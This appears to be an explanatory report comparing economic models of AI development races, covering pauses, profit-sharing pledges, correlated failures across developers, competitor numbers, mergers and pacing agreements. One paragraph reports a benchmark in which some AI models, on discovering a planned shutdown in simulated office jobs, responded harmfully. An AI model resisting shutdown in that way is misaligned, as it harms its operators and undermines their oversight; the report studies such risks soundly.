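When luck helps decide the race, close rivals gain much less from small cuts in safety, so they quickly become more careful. These rivals create most of the danger under public information. Luck has less effect on the choices of the weak states that gamble under private information, and it lets them win more often. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the study, concludes that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

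This supports Shah's view of information if small leads leave the outcome open. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when developers are improving an existing technology. They also suggest that states which expect fast, certain progress probably see the race as decisive. If they are right, the AI race may have become more decisive since 2013, because developers now mostly improve designs they know work.

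Their historical cases are suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller remained worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have encouraged haste even if the physics had stayed uncertain.

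Bad information sped up the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built faster. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have slowed the race, because the two sides were not close.

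### Sharing the prize on purpose

States and companies could try to reduce the winner's advantage themselves. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before two states prefer to pause. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Uncertainty about the technology, σ, reduces the effect of a lead on who wins. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following minimum costs of catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win:

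| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, a catastrophe needs to be only half as bad to sustain a mutual pause. This helps much less when a state expects its rival to race. That state would still pause only if a catastrophe were about six times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty helps more in that situation, but governments can't easily choose how predictable research is.

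For companies, the best-known proposal is the windfall clause, a pledge to share extreme profits. In the game between A and B, suppose both put a fixed fraction of their gains into a pool and split it equally. With the original 90 to 10 division, they must pool about 93% to make caution the better choice if each fast developer adds 5 percentage points of risk. If each adds 40 points, pooling 17% is enough.

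Bova and colleagues likewise find that developers have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. Suppose also that developers regard a donation to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. A pledge of 71% of the winner's gains would then induce the leader to choose total safety. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.71, because it would no longer face a 60% chance of getting nothing. A leader far enough ahead to choose total safety without a clause would only lose by signing.

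Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no developer gives up money while its rivals keep theirs. They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, and argue that this makes an early pledge credible. This is reassuring about the period before anyone wins, but it leaves open how to make the winner pay afterwards.

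The model also assumes that developers can divide the prize and exchange it like money. This is reasonable for profits but doubtful for military power. A country that gave away most of its AI revenue could still keep the ability to disable its rivals, who would then have nearly as much reason to race as before.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that developers must share more. In the model, the first of two developers to deploy its AI pays a cost I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the developers divide its value, V, with a share S going to the follower. If it isn't, both lose D. Because this loss is the same whoever deploys, it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, and leading becomes worthwhile once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π).

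Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. If the follower gets nothing, a developer deploys once V reaches 12.5, even though the two developers together lose on average when V is below 62.5. Giving the follower 40% of V raises the deployment threshold to 62.5, so neither deploys when they would lose on average together. If D is 1,000, the follower needs 49%. The required share approaches 50% as the catastrophe gets worse.

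Tan's result depends on the follower being unable to reduce the danger by waiting. In the game between A and B, each developer that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely, so a less equal split is enough when the danger is greater. Which model fits better depends on whether a rival would deploy the same unsafe system at the same moment.

Sharing also does little to reduce the incentive that comes from a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference in the chances of safety. If D is 100 and a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is 10, equal to the cost of deployment in the example. Each developer can believe that it is the safer one, and an equal split of the prize would still leave both with this reason to deploy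 first.

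## What changes when every developer can cause the catastrophe

In the single-winner model, only the winner's safety level affects the risk. But a developer in second place can also lose control of its AI. Suppose three developers each build a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so the risk is 14.3%. With five such developers, the risk is 22.6%.

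The same arithmetic applies to states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival, and that if several powers did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%.

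### When the risks are not independent

Suppose all three developers rely on the same safety technique, which works for all of them or for none. The total risk is then only 5%, because the second and third systems fail only when the first does. The risk can also be partly shared. If a shared flaw has a 3% chance of making all three systems fail, and the rest of each system's 5% risk is independent, the total is 8.9%.

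For a given risk per system, correlated failures make a catastrophe less likely than independent ones would, but they make it much more likely that every system fails at once. If three systems each have a 5% risk of failing, all three fail about once in 8,000 cases when the risks are independent, but once in 20 when they are perfectly correlated. This matters if a safe system could help contain a dangerous one.

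Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

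Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote and then compared their mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the most different fifth.

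Harmful behaviour seems to vary more between companies. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 simulated office jobs. In each, the model discovered a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and a chance to respond harmfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did so, while the worst models, two of Google's Gemini models, had rates up to 62 percentage points higher. This is evidence against perfect correlation, although office misconduct is only a distant proxy for a catastrophe.

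Shared safety methods are probably a more direct concern than shared wrong answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that combining several safety techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. If developers copy one another's techniques, their safeguards could also fail under the same conditions.

Some models of AI races don't add up risks across developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a disaster happens when technology crosses an unknown threshold, so only the most advanced system determines the current risk, and a follower adds none until it takes the lead. This assumption suits dangers that come with a given level of capability, whoever reaches it, while adding up the risks is more appropriate for accidents that depend on what each developer does, such as a badly monitored training run.

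### What a month of delay is worth

The economist Li Gan takes the second approach in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026. (Gan is its sole author. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn wrote the separate paper on fragmentation, which Gan cites.)

Gan models several developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. At full speed, a developer spends half of its computing power on capability research and completes the takeoff period in 18 months.

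The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across months and developers. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 5% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.051, so three independent developers have a combined hazard of 0.154, which again gives a 14.3% probability of catastrophe.

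Slowing down has two opposite effects on the hazard. It gives safety research more time, and in Gan's numbers a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But it also means spending more months with AI systems that are already dangerous. The net effect is what Gan calls the value of a month:

V = (hazard added by a little more research) ÷ (months saved by that research)

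At full speed, raising the research share by one percentage point saves about 0.112 months and adds about 0.0093 to the cumulative hazard. V is therefore 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If every developer slowed down enough to finish a month later, the cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

In the main version of the model, V falls as developers slow down, because each extra month of delay removes less hazard than the one before. Developers slow down until V no longer outweighs what they would lose by delaying another month.

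### Where developers stop slowing down

Under a common rule, every developer slows down together. They all benefit from the full reduction in hazard, V, and their chances of winning the prize stay the same. The only cost is having to wait longer for the payoff, which Gan represents with a monthly discount rate, r. The best common rule for the developers therefore slows them until:

V = r

Now suppose each developer chooses its own speed, but finishing early doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. There are N developers, and each contributes an equal share of the hazard. If one of them delays by a month, the total hazard falls by only V/N, but that developer still pays the full cost, r. It stops slowing down when V/N = r, so:

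V = Nr

The hazard externality causes the difference between Nr and r. A developer that delays also protects the other N − 1 developers, but it ignores this benefit. A developer in Gan's model, unlike one in Tan's, can reduce the danger by waiting, so it has some reason to slow down, but not enough.

When developers compete for the prize, delay also lowers a developer's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures decisiveness. If all N developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N − 1)/N². The prize makes up a fraction π of everything the developers stand to receive, and they keep the rest whoever wins. A month's delay therefore reduces a developer's expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

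A racing developer stops slowing down when its share of the hazard reduction equals both costs:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The three thresholds are then:

| How developers choose their speed | Threshold | Hazard reduction needed to accept another month |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | r | 0.25% |
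| Separately, with no contest | Nr | 0.75% |
| Separately, racing for the prize | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

Suppose another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 5%. If all three developers waited, each would gain 5% and lose 0.25% from the later payoff. If only one waited, it would gain a third of 5%, about 1.7%, but lose the same 0.25% plus another 2.5% because its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%. So each developer refuses to wait alone, even though all three would be better off waiting together.

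### How fast the developers go

These thresholds produce very different takeoffs. Gan reports the following results, including one for a common rule that may delay the finish by no more than 12 months:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
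| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A developer can finish with only 0.06% of its computing power because Gan assumes total computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times what a full-speed developer had for research at the start. The common rule is close to a long pause followed by research on a much larger stock of chips.

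### Adding developers

The racing threshold is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. A developer with more rivals bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. With four or five developers, research reaches the model's upper limit of 95%, and safety gets the other 5%. That leaves nothing for customers, which is unrealistic for companies that need revenue to pay for their chips.

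These results leave out the effect in the opening example, where each extra developer adds its own 5% risk. In Gan's main version, when all developers move at the same speed, the total hazard depends on that speed and not on how many developers there are. The rise from 53% to 75% with three developers instead of two therefore comes entirely from the faster race.

Gan also tries giving each developer its own fixed hazard, so that a fourth developer adds a third to the total at any given speed. If all four raced at the speed three would choose, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. Each would actually go slightly slower, because under this assumption the racing threshold peaks at three developers and is about 8.0% with four. Extra developers can therefore slow each one down, but the total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five. Gan shows this only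 for these particular numbers, and other models differ on the effect of adding competitors.

### Publishing every finding at once

If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all have the same knowledge. No one could get ahead, so there would be no race.

The hazard externality would disappear too. With three developers, each one's research would account for a third of everyone's progress and a third of the total hazard. For each month that a developer slowed itself, it would reduce the hazard by V/3 but delay the shared finish by only a third of a month, a loss of r/3. It would therefore stop slowing down when V = r, as it would under a common rule. The takeoff would again last 69 months, with a 6% risk of catastrophe.

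Real publication would fall short of this. A developer that published everything three months late could keep a three-month head start, which at Gan's value of κ multiplies its odds of beating each rival by about 1.25. Developers could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published.

A more limited proposal uses the same incentive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this computing power to improve its models would supply all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. This makes cheating less attractive, but companies would still compete over research done with the rest of their computing power.

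### One developer slowing alone

If one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction Gan finds when the same limit applies to all three. Most of the drop to 57% comes from the developer's own restraint, since the probability would still fall to about 61% if its rivals didn't slow at all.

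The restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common speed would be as fragile as one in the game between A and B.

When one developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large relative to what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan's example lies exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown by one developer doesn't affect the others, but a large one does slow them.

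If the danger lay at a shared threshold, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one developer's withdrawal would not lower the risk at all, because two rivals that carried on at the same speed would reach that threshold just as soon.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. It also thought that regulation based on risk assessments might reduce the 75% to around 40%, or roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would create a total risk of 42%.

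Gan also assumed the racing speed, at which developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose κ to produce it. At that speed V is 8.3%, but discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if developers raced at this speed, but it doesn't show that they do.

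The required contest is fairly mild. With κ at 0.075, a developer a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a certain win in the single-winner model. But this assumes that the prize is half of what the developers stand to gain. If it were a quarter, κ would have to double, and a one-year lead would multiply a developer's odds against each rival by 6 instead of 2.5. Halving κ from 0.075, with everything else unchanged, lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%.

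In the paper, the risk is 75% when developers race and 6% under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of that 69-point gap. Removing it has a smaller effect if developers first start counting all the hazard from their own research while still competing for the prize. Their threshold then falls from 8.3% to 2.75% and the risk falls to 33%, so removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

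The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that bears only a third of the hazard it creates must reduce the total hazard three times as much to justify any given private loss, including falling behind in the contest. Averaging the two orders assigns 65% of the credit to the contest, but there is no single correct way to divide it.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 11.8%, developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no contest, and no value of κ can reproduce the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan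 argues that the risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in these general estimates.

Another limitation is that developers can't choose how much safety work to do. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. So Gan doesn't expect safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, to slow the race.

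An earlier model, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, does let developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces the total risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often raises it.

Delay is valuable in Gan's model only because safety research makes progress. Without that progress, waiting would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. A short takeoff also makes exposure more important, because the same total danger falls in fewer months. If full-speed takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make 50% research an equilibrium. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to nine months, developers race at the 95% limit, and the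 risk is 77%, compared with 10% under a common rule.

The order of the thresholds does not depend on these guesses. If a delay reduces the risk, each developer contributes part of that risk, and developers would rather be paid sooner, then a developer acting alone will stop slowing down too early. This holds even with no prize to win, and also when the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were 5%, V would be 0.31% a month at the assumed racing speed. That is too low for separate developers to accept a delay, which takes 0.75%, but high enough for a common rule to impose one, which takes 0.25%.

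The drop from 75% to 6% is much less secure, since a domestic rule can't hold back foreign developers for years. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan warns in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that domestic rules can raise global risk if they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when a foreign follower can catch up at a high level of capability. If a country could delay for only 12 months, the relevant result would be the fall from 75% to 47%. That is still a larger reduction than one developer achieves by stopping almost all of its capability research.

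## Whether more competitors means less safety

Competition policy usually treats more competitors as better, because rivalry lowers prices and speeds up innovation. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, took this view of AI in March 2026, calling it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs", with one overtaking another on some benchmark every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

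In Gan's model, that kind of rivalry makes the takeoff dangerous, and a third or fourth developer makes it more dangerous. In a model by the economist Mattias Polborn, once there are two competitors, adding more usually makes the race safer. The results of these models differ mainly because they are built on different assumptions about where a new competitor gets its resources, whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe, and how bad it is to lose.

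### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives, but delays its arrival. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, so a new firm takes chips and researchers from existing ones. When more firms divide the pool, a larger share goes to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

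An example that is not from the paper shows why. Suppose the industry has 1,200 researchers, half working on speed and half on safety, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the researchers working on speed. A single firm would win anyway, so moving researchers from safety to speed would only make it finish sooner.

Suppose two equal firms each have 300 researchers working on speed and 300 on safety. If one firm moves 60 from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 54.5%, a relative gain of 9%. With six equal firms, each has 100 researchers on speed and 100 on safety. If one moves 20 from safety to speed, its chance rises from 16.7% to 19.4%, a relative gain of 16%. The firm gives up a fifth of its safety staff in both cases, but its relative gain is larger with six firms because its rivals employ a larger share of all the researchers working on speed.

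Dividing safety researchers among more firms does further harm if the firms don't share their safety work. Six teams of 100 might each solve the same problems, while two teams of 300 could make more progress.

The assumption that developers share a fixed pool of resources fits AI better over short periods than long ones. Nobody can quickly increase the supply of advanced chips or experienced researchers, so a new developer mostly draws them away from others. Over several years, competition can attract investors and lead suppliers to build more factories, so a new developer can enlarge the pool as well as take a share of it.

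### Racing for something with a negative value

Competition raises the risk of doom and also makes success less attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms below which achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm. Above that number, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway.

For example, suppose the winner gets 100 and the losers get 0 if the race ends safely, but every firm gets −300 if it ends in doom. If the risk of doom is 20%, the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If more competition raises the risk to 30%, the expected payoff falls to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. It is zero when the risk is 25%.

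Suppose four equal firms are racing at a 30% risk of doom. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so each expects 0.7 × 25 − 90 = −72.5. A firm that left would expect −90 if the others carried on at the same risk, because it would still face doom but have no chance of the prize. Staying is therefore the better choice, even though every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. This is worse than the original game between A and B, where both developers raced but still expected to gain from the technology.

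Dziuda gives the same explanation, that firms carry on because other firms are racing, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms might sincerely support regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to keep up.

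Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and therefore invest less in reducing it.

### When extra resources help

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, and raise it if the number is above. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from success has something to protect, so it spends enough of the extra resources on safety. Once success has a negative expected value, a firm competes mainly because its rivals do, and it spends more of the extra resources on speed.

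This complicates proposals to tax or ration computing power. In an industry with few firms, a limit on chips could delay AGI but leave each firm with too little computing power to spare for safety. With many firms, the same limit would make AGI both later and safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. To apply this advice, a government would have to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number, which depends on how likely doom is and how much firms fear it.

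The model also supports adding a cautious competitor that the government runs or backs. Such a project could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to slow down. A new entrant can therefore reduce the risk if it differs enough from the firms already competing.

### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops the assumption of a fixed pool. Each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and have no direct downside. A catastrophe happens if any developer passes an unknown threshold, so the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone.

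A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can always gain by relaxing its restrictions, because it becomes more competitive without adding any danger. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction. They stop loosening when the chance of winning more no longer justifies the added risk.

Let p be how much more winning is worth than surviving without the prize, divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Let a be decisiveness, the exponent in the contest success function. Suppose all N developers have the same level of restrictions and one loosens its own by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by a(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Multiplying this by p gives its expected gain if there is no catastrophe.

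The cost depends on E, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a developer loosens its restrictions by 1%. If survival fell from 60% to 58.8%, for example, E would be 2. A catastrophe costs the developer 1, plus the p/N it could otherwise expect from the contest. The gain equals the cost when:

a(N − 1)p/N² = E(1 + p/N), so E = a(N − 1)p/(N(N + p))

The last expression is the competitive pressure. The higher it is, the more dangerous another step has to be before developers stop. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, so the equilibrium risk is the pressure divided by one plus the pressure. With a = 1, this gives:

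| Developers | Pressure if p = 0.1 | Risk if p = 0.1 | Pressure if p = 10 | Risk if p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.45 | 31% |

When the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, having two developers is the worst case for safety. A developer that loosens its restrictions bears the full loss from a catastrophe no matter how many others also die, but the slight improvement it gains is less likely to decide the contest when it has many rivals. In Gan's main version, by contrast, each developer gives less weight to the danger as the number of developers grows.

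When the prize is large, most of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe is its expected share of the prize. This share shrinks as rivals enter, so the developer has less reason to be careful. Going from N to N + 1 developers increases the pressure if p exceeds N² − N − 1. The pressure is therefore greatest with two developers if p is below 1, three if it is between 1 and 5, and four if it is between 5 and 11.

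### How bad it is to lose

Polborn considers it a mild assumption that p is below 1. At p = 1, a developer would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Almost anyone would refuse that bet if losing the contest meant continuing an ordinary life.

But many people who worry about an AI race assume that losing would be terrible. In the original game between A and B, winning is 80 points better than losing, and losing is 10 points better than a catastrophe, so p is 8. In terms of enmity, e, p equals e/(1 − e), so it is below 1 only if enmity is below one half. At full enmity, the pressure becomes a(N − 1)/N, which rises with every added developer.

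This explains some of the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues, whose most extreme examples assume full enmity. A company that expects to survive in second place might have a low p, while a government that expects to be conquered if it loses might have a high one. The government would then become more reckless as the number of competitors rose from two to three or four.

Decisiveness matters more than the number of competitors. With two developers and p = 0.1, raising decisiveness (a) from 1 to 30 increases the risk from 2.3% to 42%, although each developer still considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. With five developers and a = 30, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 32%. This is too low because the formula ensures only that no developer would gain from a small change to its restrictions. A developer that loosened its restrictions by 5% all at once would raise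 its chance of winning from 20% to 52%, which would be worth the added risk. When no developer would gain from a larger change either, the risk is about 38%, so going from two developers to five reduces the risk less than the formula suggests.

These figures also assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for everyone to remove all restrictions, because no developer can then make the world safer by restoring its own.

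### One reckless entrant

In the same model, only the developer with the highest p determines how loose the restrictions become. The others match it because they would lose the contest by staying stricter, without preventing a catastrophe. With a = 1, if two developers have a p of 0.1 and a third enters with a p of 1, the risk rises from 2.3% to 14%. If the third also had a p of 0.1, the risk would instead fall to 2.1%.

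*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe and the least cautious of them may decide what happens. Each new entrant makes it more likely that someone will want the prize too much or underestimate the danger. The safety benefit of extra competitors in Polborn's model therefore depends on newcomers being no more reckless than existing developers.

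A cautious public project would also help less in this model than in the one with a fixed pool. It might take some business from private developers, but it couldn't offset the danger from the least restrained of them.

### Safety that customers can judge

For ordinary products, competition often makes companies more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to others.

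The model covers risks such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation, some of which customers can notice and punish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or difficult to trace. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. Competition could therefore make chatbots more polite and reliable while making developers less careful to avoid losing control of a future system.

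Competition can make companies too slow as well as too fast. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI immediately or test it privately first. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market, which can push both firms to deploy too early. This is especially likely if their technologies are similar, because when one firm's AI is safe, its rival's is likely to be safe too, and the firm then gains more from having deployed first.

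But similar technologies also let a firm learn from its rival's mistakes. If private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to release the technology to the public first, even when both would earn more by deploying together. As the chance of an unsafe AI rises, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little. When the chance is high enough, neither firm would deploy immediately even if they cooperated.

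Choi and colleagues assume that firms can undo a deployment. Waiting for a rival to discover problems makes sense when the risk is a faulty product, but it doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that would destroy it along with its rival.

### How the models compare

| Model | Whose AI can cause the catastrophe | Resources | Effect of an added competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Each developer has its own capability | Usually raises the risk, but can lower it under private information |
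| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The first firm's to reach AGI | Firms divide a fixed pool | Raises the risk |
| Polborn | The least restrained developer's | No pool, and loosening restrictions is free | Beyond two, lowers the risk if p is below 1; otherwise raises it up to a point |
| Gan, main version | Any developer's, with a fixed total hazard at a given speed | Each developer has its own computing power | Raises the risk until research reaches its limit |
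| Gan, fixed hazard per developer | Any developer's, with their hazards added together | Each developer has its own computing power | Can slow each developer, but raises the total risk for one to five developers |

On balance, the models suggest that more competitors mean more danger, especially if losing is very bad or each newcomer can cause its own accident. But the size of the effect varies greatly. In Polborn's example with p = 10, going from three developers to five raises the risk by only about one percentage point, while a lone developer would face no competitive pressure.

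### What a merger would change

A merger of the last two developers would end the contest in any of these models. A merger that leaves two or more developers could lower or raise the risk. In Polborn's model with a = 1, reducing three equal developers to two lowers the risk from 34% to 29% if p is 10, but raises it from 2.1% to 2.3% if p is 0.1.

The risk also depends on who controls the merged company. Suppose two developers have a p of 0.1 and a third has a p of 1, so the risk is 14%. The risk falls to 2.3% if a cautious developer takes over the reckless one and sets its policy, but stays at 14% if the two cautious developers merge. An authority that looked only at market shares would miss this difference.

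Gan's comparison of two developers with three only roughly describes a merger, because it removes the third developer's chips, which a merged company would keep. In the model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of research, so a company that doubled its computing power would work about 41% faster if it devoted the same share to research. It could use the extra speed to finish sooner or to spend more on safety. The model with a fixed pool of resources is closer to a real merger because the resources stay in the industry.

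Partial ownership can weaken a race without a full merger. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%. A company that owns part of a rival profits when that rival wins, so its enmity toward that rival is lower. Competition authorities dislike such stakes because they make companies less eager to compete.

Other policies could reduce the advantage of moving first without changing the number of developers. Choi and colleagues list three sources of this advantage: data from users, AI that helps to build its successor, and the difficulty customers have in switching services. Rules that made it easier to move personal data and settings between AI services would reduce that difficulty, increasing market competition while making a small lead less valuable. A subsidy for new developers would also increase competition, but it could make the race more dangerous.

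Liability law could also help. Suppose an unsafe AI would cause harm of 100, of which its developer would have to pay 20 and others would bear 80, four times as much. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist would then choose the socially best time to deploy if consumers' benefit were also four times its profit. With two competitors, liability isn't enough, because each still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation when governments can't do much about first-mover advantages. They also note that several competition authorities have published reports on AI models, but that none has systematically examined how competition affects safety.

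### Agreements between competitors

Developers could agree to slow down together without merging, but in the United States this could break antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

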